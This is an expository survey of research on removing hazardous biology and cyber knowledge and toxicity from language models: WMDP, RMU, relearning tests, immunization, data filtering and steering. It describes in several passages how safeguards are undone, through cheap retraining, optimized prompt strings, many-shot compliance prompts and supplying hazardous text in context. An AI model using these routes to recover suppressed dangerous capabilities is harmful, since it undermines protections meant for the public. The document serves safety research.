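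Several details may explain why good benchmark scores did not lead to more success. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Experts write most biology benchmarks in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so access alone was probably not the limiting factor.

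*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The questions resemble those in WMDP more than laboratory work does, so it is not surprising that the models' knowledge carried over. Together, the two studies suggest that such knowledge helps novices plan and answer questions, but so far helps them much less in carrying out laboratory work.

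Neither study compared a model that had undergone unlearning with its original, and Hong and colleagues did not use WMDP to choose their models, so there is no direct evidence on how much protection a lower WMDP score provides. If a model with all its knowledge gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, unlearning could have prevented only that much. The benefit could be greater with trained biologists, who can make better use of a model's answers, or with later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

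### Why researchers still use WMDP

A trial like this takes weeks of laboratory time and dozens of volunteers, so nobody could repeat it for every new unlearning method. WMDP is free and runs automatically, and its questions are safe enough to publish, so any research group can check another's results. O'Brien and colleagues, who documented its shortcuts, still defend multiple-choice questions as a standardized, scalable measure of what a model knows. Such questions also suit models not trained for conversation, which cannot easily take part in a more realistic test.

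There is some evidence that results on the public questions also hold for more dangerous ones. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr on the 122 biology questions they had withheld, and its accuracy was similar to that on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This supports the decision to leave out the most sensitive material. But the withheld questions have the same format and were written the same way, so they probably share the shortcuts, and a method that disrupts anything resembling virology would lower both scores.

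Perspective's toxicity scores became less reliable as toxic text grew rare, but researchers could discover this by asking people to read the output. WMDP can overstate a model's knowledge when the model uses shortcuts to answer questions, or understate it after RMU. Checking WMDP scores against real harm is far harder than having people read for toxicity.

Developers still use WMDP to describe new models as well as to test unlearning. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models with downloadable weights score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions. GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 82%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry questions and cautions that different scores do not directly establish that models differ in their ability to help with chemical misuse.

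*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 31% used WMDP or TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. Several papers used only WMDP to measure what a model had forgotten, although Li and colleagues had warned that this could give "a false sense of model safety".

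## Whether unlearned knowledge comes back with further training

Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, reported that further training on the forget set restored a model's score on the computer security questions. RMU may have left the knowledge in the weights, where further training made it accessible again, or it may have removed the knowledge, which the model then relearned from the forget set.

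Relearning tests usually judge whether unlearning removed knowledge by how quickly the model regains it with further training. It is hard to say how fast is too fast without comparing the model to one that never had the knowledge, and training one from scratch is expensive. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that largely avoids this problem.

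### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger take a model trained to unlearn the dates of 785 historical events, retrain it on 628 of the dates, then ask it for the other 157. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. If the retrained model correctly answers 1980, and gets most of the other held-out dates right too, it must have kept them in its weights.

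Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can bring back others because unlearning changed how the model handles all of them. For example, the model may have learned to avoid correct dates in general. Retraining it on some correct dates would undo this and make the others available too. If unlearning had erased every date, retraining would restore only the dates it covered.

Deeb and Roger also define removal precisely. They take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it were 1949, the training data would have contained that year instead, and the original model would have slightly different weights. Let Y be the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

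I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means that even someone who could read the unlearned weights perfectly would have to guess between 1948 and 1949. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts instead. High accuracy is strong evidence that the model kept the information. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of removal, because the weights may still hold the information in a form that this retraining does not reach.

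They used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- questions from MMLU, grouped so that the retraining and the test covered different subjects
- 785 questions from the biology and computer security parts of WMDP, left after they had removed questions that overlapped or tested a skill
- randomly generated birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning

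Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters: RMU, gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers stated as facts. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so it could not succeed just by repeating sentences. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

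Their measure of success is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. Most of the knowledge came back, but the rate can overstate how much because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 80% of the original's margin over chance.

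Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy fell to 25% even on the retain set, but retraining still restored much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten. So RMU's failure to remove the dates was not due to the need to protect general ability.

### An exception and a corrected mistake

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Because the recovery rate is a share of the original model's score, which cannot exceed 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods must have scored below 35% on the held-out birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining. The test therefore detected little remaining knowledge of the birthdays after these two methods.

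An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, because retraining seemed to recover the unlearned information. But its list of birthdays accidentally included some names more than once, with different dates. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the list, and most of the recovery disappeared.

They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts learned that way easier to remove. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often makes only a small change on top of a model's existing abilities. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on facts about fictional authors and then test methods for removing them, may overstate how well unlearning works on facts from pretraining. But the evidence comes from a single set of birthdays, and the result could also depend on the facts being random.

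Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%. The test therefore worked even when unlearning had suppressed some people's birthdays and not others'.

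Retraining a model on half of the unlearned facts and testing it on the other half could still miss facts that the model suppressed separately, each in a different part of the network. This test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practice on one half of a skill usually improves the other half.

Łucki and colleagues found that light training on text unrelated to the hazardous knowledge restored most of an unlearned model's WMDP biology score. This training had about the same effect on a model they had trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions, so unlearning resembled ordinary safety training in this respect.

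### Whether the tests taught the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that some tests put information into the model and then count it as recovered. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that predates TOFU and so could not have read about its fictional authors. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, trained the model on up to 500 of them and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose substantially, although it had no old knowledge to recover. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn while knowing little about any particular author. Someone who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily conclude that unlearning had failed.

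The same problem can affect tests that change only the prompt. In one earlier test, an automated search found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's WMDP biology score to almost 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information and that the correct answers would take up only about 1,430, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

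This calculation gives only an upper limit. The search used fewer than ten questions, so any other answers in the string would have had to come from the models it used. They could have, because one of those models was the original, before unlearning. Feng and colleagues also ran a search on a model that had memorized the test, and the resulting string raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Success with such a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the unlearned model itself had kept the knowledge.

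They also show that the result depends on how a test reads the model's answer. They compared RMU with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), which is essentially DPO without the preferred texts. For each forget-set text, let N be the probability that the model now assigns to it, divided by the probability that the original model assigned. The loss is

−(2/β) log sigmoid(−β log N)

When β is 1, this simplifies to 2 log(1 + N). It starts at 1.39 and approaches zero as the text becomes very unlikely, so lowering the text's probability further gains less and less. Gradient ascent has no such limit, which helps explain why it can wreck a model.

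After retraining, the unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy on WMDP biology when Feng and colleagues scored them by the most probable answer letter, A to D. When they compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, the models did not recover in the same way, especially after NPO. With the prompts found by search, accuracy was also higher when scored by letter (53.9%) than when the model had to write the answer (26.3%). A model may therefore regain the ability to choose the right option without being able to state it.

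### Which results survive

Deeb and Roger's result on historical dates holds up best against these objections. Like the birthday questions, the date questions offer a choice among four years, and a model that knew none of the birthdays reached only 31.2% after practice with that format. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the dates test on Llama 3.1 in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The model gave 33.0% of the dates correctly after RMU. Retraining raised this to 64.3%, close to the original model's 68.4%, and practice with the format cannot plausibly explain a rise of 31 points.

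The WMDP result is less certain because Deeb and Roger did not report the same check for it. A model could learn shortcuts during retraining, such as choosing the longest option. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, retraining after RMU raised the biology score from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% for the original model. Much of that gain could come from such shortcuts, although the reduced set of questions may offer fewer of them.

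Relearning the answers also can't explain recovery after training on unrelated text, since that text doesn't contain them. But those scores, too, came from comparing the multiple-choice letters A to D. So there is good evidence that RMU and similar methods suppress facts from pretraining, but it is much less clear how much usable knowledge of hazardous biology comes back.

### Sturdier unlearning

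Forgotten facts may return together partly because models forget them together. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report by the developers of the unlearning method MUDMAN, describes making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France. The model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. It had apparently lost part of its grasp of the word "capital", so training on any other capital could restore that grasp and, with it, the fact about Paris.

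*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to avoid this collateral damage. For each weight, the method calculates whether unlearning would raise or lower it, and whether training on the retain set would raise or lower it. It changes the weight only if both would move it in the same direction.

MUDMAN also regularly copies the model, trains the copy on the forget set, and uses it to work out how to change the original. The researchers suspect that ordinary unlearning stops making progress once it has suppressed the knowledge, because training can no longer find the weights responsible. In the copy, the knowledge is active again, so unlearning can continue.

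After a fixed amount of retraining, MUDMAN outperformed an earlier method, TAR, by 40%. The comparison used a simplified version of TAR and models with at most a billion parameters. Sondej and colleagues did not run Deeb and Roger's test, which they recommend to find out whether a method removes knowledge or just makes it harder to recover. In a discussion of the progress report, Roger called the WMDP results surprisingly weak and said that methods of this type tend to do poorly against unanticipated retraining. The developers agreed that the drop in accuracy was underwhelming and blamed it partly on a forget set that had little in common with WMDP.

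Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause of the fragility in a model's internal vectors. These vectors vary a great deal in a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly in many others, called minor components. Existing methods mostly changed the vectors along the dominant components, where retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Changes along minor components were more durable. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

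1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change along it, but only 3% of the change along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, MCU (Minor Component Unlearning), leaves the dominant components out of the unlearning loss, so that training works on the rest. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains part of each layer to produce outputs unlike its original ones. They also used CIR, from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), which removes dominant components from the weight updates instead of the loss. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly after unlearning and after retraining.

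| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU and MCU | 28.0 → 48.7 | 28.8 → 53.9 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

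The last row is a large improvement on the methods Deeb and Roger tested. It also preserved most general ability, as MMLU fell by at most 1.3 points from 65.1, compared with 8 to 20 points for RMU in the same experiments. Most of the improvement came from CIR, however. MCU on its own made little difference on WMDP, and the three points it added to CIR in biology could easily be chance. Its contribution in computer security is more convincing, because the score after retraining was 31.6% when Xiao and colleagues left out the dominant directions and 37.6% when they left out the same number of random ones.

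The biology score of 26.4% may even be too low for lost knowledge alone to explain. Like Zephyr's score after RMU, it is well below the roughly 40% that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models reached on the full set of questions. A model that had lost only its knowledge of the subject should still pick up some shortcuts from hundreds of practice questions. If its score stays near chance, unlearning may have also damaged its ability to learn from such questions. This is only a suspicion, because the two sets of questions differ, but Xiao and colleagues could test it by giving the same practice to a model that had never learned the subject.

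### Making a model hard to retrain

Model immunization explicitly aims to make models resist learning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) prepare a model so that it learns slowly from later training on harmful material.

Training works like walking downhill on a landscape in which height represents the loss. If a valley has very steep sides and an almost level floor, the walker has to take small steps to avoid overshooting, and therefore moves slowly along the floor. The condition number κ is the curvature in the steepest direction divided by the curvature in the flattest. For a simple bowl-shaped landscape and a suitable step size, the squared distance to the lowest point after t steps is at most

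(1 − 1/κ)^t × the squared distance at the start

After 50 steps, less than 1% of the squared distance can remain when κ is 10, but up to 95% can remain when κ is 1,000.

Earlier immunization methods tried to make κ large for harmful material. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the formula gives only a maximum, and training may still be much faster. Their method, BECON, therefore also looks for a plateau, where each training step reduces the loss on harmful material only slightly.

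One study unlearned WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B using NPO, with and without BECON. After retraining on 60 samples from the forget set, the model unlearned with BECON got about 36% of the questions right. The model unlearned with NPO alone got about 63% right, roughly the same as Zephyr before any unlearning.

Feng and colleagues warn that some of this recovery may be new learning, because the samples came from the forget set. Both models saw the same number of samples, though, so the comparison is still good evidence that BECON slows relearning. It doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone, because a plateau would slow both the return of old knowledge and the learning of new facts.

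The protection also wears off with further training. In a related experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained an immunized model on harmful instructions alone. After five passes through the data, a moderation model classified 1% of its answers to dangerous requests as harmful. After 100 passes the share was 52.5%, only slightly below the 55% to 56% for two earlier defences. Nguyen and colleagues describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning, not preventing it.

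### What remains unproved

No one has shown that any of these methods removes hazardous knowledge from a large model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work through mid-2026 and concluded that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting, meaning that none matches a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. That standard is stricter than safety requires, but they also conclude that current tests cannot certify that removal will withstand determined attempts at recovery.

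Researchers can't look up a fact in a large model's weights, so they have to infer what knowledge is left from how the model responds to further training. A poor response can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model has become hard to train. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* therefore studies unlearning in a two-layer network, where researchers can inspect the stored knowledge directly.

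Resistance to one round of retraining may not last either. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, and reached the same accuracy as with the original model after trying a wider range of training settings. Xiao and colleagues' formula also suggests that resistance can be overcome, since a large enough T reverses changes even along minor components. They argue separately that retraining could not reliably rebuild those components even with unlimited steps, but this argument depends on simplifying assumptions. They have not tested MCU against jailbreaks.

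Xiao and colleagues also leave unclear how much unlearning harms knowledge of neighbouring subjects. They report an MMLU average and the loss on Wikipedia text, and either could look normal even if a model had lost most of its knowledge of virology, as happened with RMU. Models never trained on the hazardous papers don't retain suppressed knowledge from them, which is one argument for filtering the training data instead.

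### What comes back after detoxification

The internal evidence is similar for toxicity, since DPO leaves GPT-2's toxic vectors almost unchanged. But researchers can't easily run Deeb and Roger's test on toxicity, because insults are related to each other in a way that dates are not. A model retrained on some insults learns to be insulting, so it will produce others whether or not it had kept them. This makes it harder to tell recovery from new learning, as in the REPO experiments.

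Those experiments reversed between 15% and 46% of the reduction in toxicity, while retraining after RMU brought back nearly all of the historical dates. The experiments used different models, amounts of training and scales, so the results don't show that toxicity returns more slowly. Both toxicity and unlearned knowledge can return quickly or by accident. Training on harmless text made a detoxified Gemma-2B more toxic, and Xiao and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks undid unlearning.

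Methods that help a model unlearn knowledge may not help it unlearn tendencies. Sondej and colleagues had only partial success when they tried to make a small model unlearn cruelty using questions and answers about animal abuse. Training against a retrained copy, which had helped with biology, made no difference. They suggest that cruelty may be a shallower trait than the knowledge and skills in their other experiments. In the discussion of their progress report, Roger asked why anyone would use unlearning for such a trait if ordinary refusal training already made the model behave well. One of the developers replied that later changes to a model can disrupt its refusals.

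For toxicity, that kind of accident is probably the main concern. A company that adapts a detoxified model for customer service doesn't want it to produce insults again, and people who want insults can write them without a model. Hazardous knowledge is more valuable to the people unlearning is meant to keep it from. An attacker who has downloaded a model can retrain it repeatedly, with different data and settings, and needs to succeed only once. Some virologists and security researchers would also have good reasons to retrain a model to recover this knowledge.

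## Filtering the training data: biology papers and toxic web pages

A relearning test is easier to interpret when the unlearned model can be compared with one that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models from scratch, without most of the text on dangerous biology, and found it unusually hard to teach them that material afterward. In earlier experiments with toxic text, however, some models trained without it were easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it.

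### Leaving out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages and the last 50 billion from a richer mix, about 30% of it research papers and Wikipedia.

The main filter was a list of terms. A language model processed 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set, extracted technical terms that rarely occur in general text, and checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "immunodeficient mice", and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In a test that included web pages, the filter caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

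The researchers accepted this imprecision and removed every flagged web page, 8.4% of the total or about 35 million documents. They tried two filters on the richer mix. The strong filter again removed everything the list flagged, 9.4% of documents. The weak filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept almost half of them. The classifier was still strict, removing a document if any part of it scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other text replaced what the filters removed, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

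The table compares the unfiltered model with the one trained using the weak filter, in percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, the 868 stricter questions | 43.2 | 33.9 |
| MMLU | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a word from a long passage) | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.2 | 55.8 |

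Filtering removed about half of the model's margin over guessing on the WMDP questions. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. To check whether the filtered models were simply less used to exam questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models in the table on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

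Filtering out hazardous biology hardly changed general ability, whereas Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filters all lowered the LAMBADA score, and the strictest lowered it severely. Hazardous biology seems easier to remove from a web corpus than toxicity, probably because it takes up less of the corpus and has a distinctive vocabulary.

However, O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the damage that filtering is most likely to cause, which is to a model's knowledge of legitimate virology. They tested school and college biology separately but left virology out because it overlaps too much with WMDP. RMU had reduced one model's virology score to the level of guessing, and a filter that removes pages for mentioning filoviruses and immunodeficient mice could well do similar harm.

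### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by retraining the models on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The test was demanding because the set includes papers that experts used to write the WMDP questions.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that is applied to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations for hazardous text point at right angles to their original direction, while those for harmless text stay the same. Before any retraining, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. The filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by such methods.

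The difference between the two approaches was even clearer after retraining on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

But 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say an attacker needs roughly that many steps to recover the lost performance, and estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the real barrier, and point out that WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000. That figure probably overstates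 the barrier, since it includes the cost of writing the questions, and the biology forget set consists of published papers. But text describing truly dangerous procedures may be much harder to find.

Filtering gives little lasting protection when the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good with others, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

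The filtered models could also regain some of the ability without any viral data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest one on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. Barez and colleagues had warned that a model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge. This result is a partial example, although predicting the effects of mutations is far from designing a pathogen.

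More precise filtering may last longer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole documents, while another replaced only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder.

An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30 of the training computation. It needed only 1/7,000 to match the model trained with individual tokens removed. Removing tokens also reduced performance on biology less for the same drop in performance on medicine. Documents about other subjects often contain a few medical sentences, and a document filter has to either keep those sentences or discard the whole document.

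Rathi and Radford also retrained their filtered and unlearned models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Their largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents but found a tenfold advantage, which may depend on the subject, the size of the model or the unlearning method used for comparison.

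Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model unlearn during pretraining. They trained on a corpus without medical text and regularly interspersed gradient ascent steps to suppress medical knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data as one trained with filtering alone. Since filtering had already removed most of the knowledge, much of this extra resistance probably comes from making the model slow to learn medicine, as model immunization does.

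To try to strengthen their filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with either subtle errors or nonsense drawn from school lessons on cells, then mixed these false papers into the last stage of training. The false papers brought no clear benefit and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at exploiting the wording of the answer options.

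### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model that wasn't trained on a paper can still use it if someone pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers in the forget set, and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well with the summary, as did the unfiltered one, so filtering had removed facts but left the models able to use biology text in the prompt.

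This weakness matters more as models become able to search the web. An attacker could connect a filtered model to a search engine and have it find information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. That is true for finding papers, but a novice may still need help to interpret and combine them.

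Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, probably because it disrupts their processing of any text on the subject. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

A filtered model's ability to read hazardous text may even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and give it access to a database of sensitive papers only when serving trusted users. This resembles the earlier proposal to offer the original model to approved virologists, but the company would not need a second model.

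All this evidence comes from models well below the current frontier. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and did not turn the models into chatbots. A much stronger model might infer more of the missing knowledge or make better use of papers in a prompt. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect in larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues.

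### Adding toxic text on purpose

Welbl and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a model trained on less toxic text writes less toxic text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked what happens if a developer then tries to detoxify the model further. (Kenneth Li led this work, and Nathaniel Li led WMDP.)

The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so any differences between the models came from adding toxic text and not from losing clean text.

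The researchers then steered the models during text generation. They did this through attention heads, which are components that pass information between words. They found the 30 heads whose activations best separated toxic from non-toxic text and shifted those activations away from toxicity by an adjustable amount. They also tried other ways to reduce toxicity, including DPO and an instruction to be respectful.

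The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The loss on ordinary web text measures damage to general ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
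| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was much more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. Steering helped most when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and helped less when the researchers added more.

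The results for DPO are the most convincing, because toxicity fell by more than half while the loss barely changed. The results for stronger steering are less convincing, partly because medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity and loss as strong steering of the clean model. The 4chan posts did help on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities, where the 4chan model scored 8.2 and the clean model 19.8 at these settings. The lowest scores are also in the range where Perspective is least reliable.

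Li and colleagues tested whether the benefit extended to deliberate attacks. They searched for strings of characters that would make the models answer harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of requests for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the one trained on 4chan, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

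### Why toxic examples might help

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model represents features of a text, such as toxicity or a particular subject, as directions among its activations. It has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature j

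Each v is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a direction with another.

Steering away from toxicity also moves the activations along any direction that overlaps with it. If the researcher moves the activations 5 units away from toxicity and the overlap with medicine is 0.8, the activations also move 4 units along the direction for medicine. If the overlap is 0.2, they move only 1 unit, so the researcher can steer harder before the model gets worse at unrelated tasks.

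Li and colleagues tested this in a tiny network with 12 features and activations of only four numbers. However the features are arranged, the largest overlap between two of them is at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. When the researchers made some features rare in the training data, those features became more entangled than the rest. As they became more common, their entanglement fell to about the network's normal level, 0.8.

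C4 contains little toxic text, so toxicity may be one of the rare features that become entangled with others in a model trained on it. This would help explain why detoxification damages unrelated abilities. But for Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues measured how well linear probes recognized toxic text, not how entangled toxicity was with other features. Adding 4chan data to the training set raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, although more attention heads had very accurate probes. That increase matters because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

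A simpler explanation is that a model can't learn to avoid toxic text it doesn't recognize. This fits Welbl and colleagues' finding that a classifier built on their most heavily filtered model was slightly worse at detecting toxicity. Both explanations could be true, since a clearer direction for toxicity would also make toxic text easier to recognize.

### Training only on safe pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of harm that included malware, fraud and violence as well as abuse. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these pages, and then taught all the models to refuse harmful requests. After this training, every model refused almost all of them.

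The differences appeared after further training on school mathematics problems, which were unrelated to safety. The model pretrained on the unfiltered pages then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on pages with a score of 0. Filtering out harmful text had apparently made the second model's refusals slightly less durable.

The researchers got better results by rewriting the harmful pages. One example turns a web page with a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding such text to the safe pages reduced compliance to 33.6%. Examples of refusals brought it down to 25.1%, and lessons on why certain acts are wrong to 20.0%. For the final version, the researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag during training. When generating text, the model avoided continuations likely to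 lead to the tag, and it complied with 8.4% of requests.

These gains don't show that raw toxic text is good for a model. The rewritten pages and refusals also gave the model many more examples of good behaviour, which could have helped even if it had never seen the originals. The direct evidence against filtering is the modest five-point increase in compliance.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), supports part of the result. They trained models on safe pages first and introduced the rewritten material at different times. Before any instruction training, models that saw only safe pages were the least safe when they generated text in the ordinary way. The safest had switched to the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training. The study shows that explaining harmful material works better than omitting it,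 but because it had no model trained on unfiltered pages, it can't show whether omitting the material is worse than doing nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two models from Maini and colleagues, one filtered and one not. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to retraining on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with several examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering therefore worked well against hazardous biology but poorly against harmful compliance, though the models differed in size and training.

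### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing precise knowledge from propensities, such as toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model trained without abusive forums still learns the words for stupidity, disgust and body parts, and can combine them into an insult. But it can't infer in the same way which mutation made a particular virus spread through the air. Such facts come from few documents, so removing those documents can keep the model from learning them.

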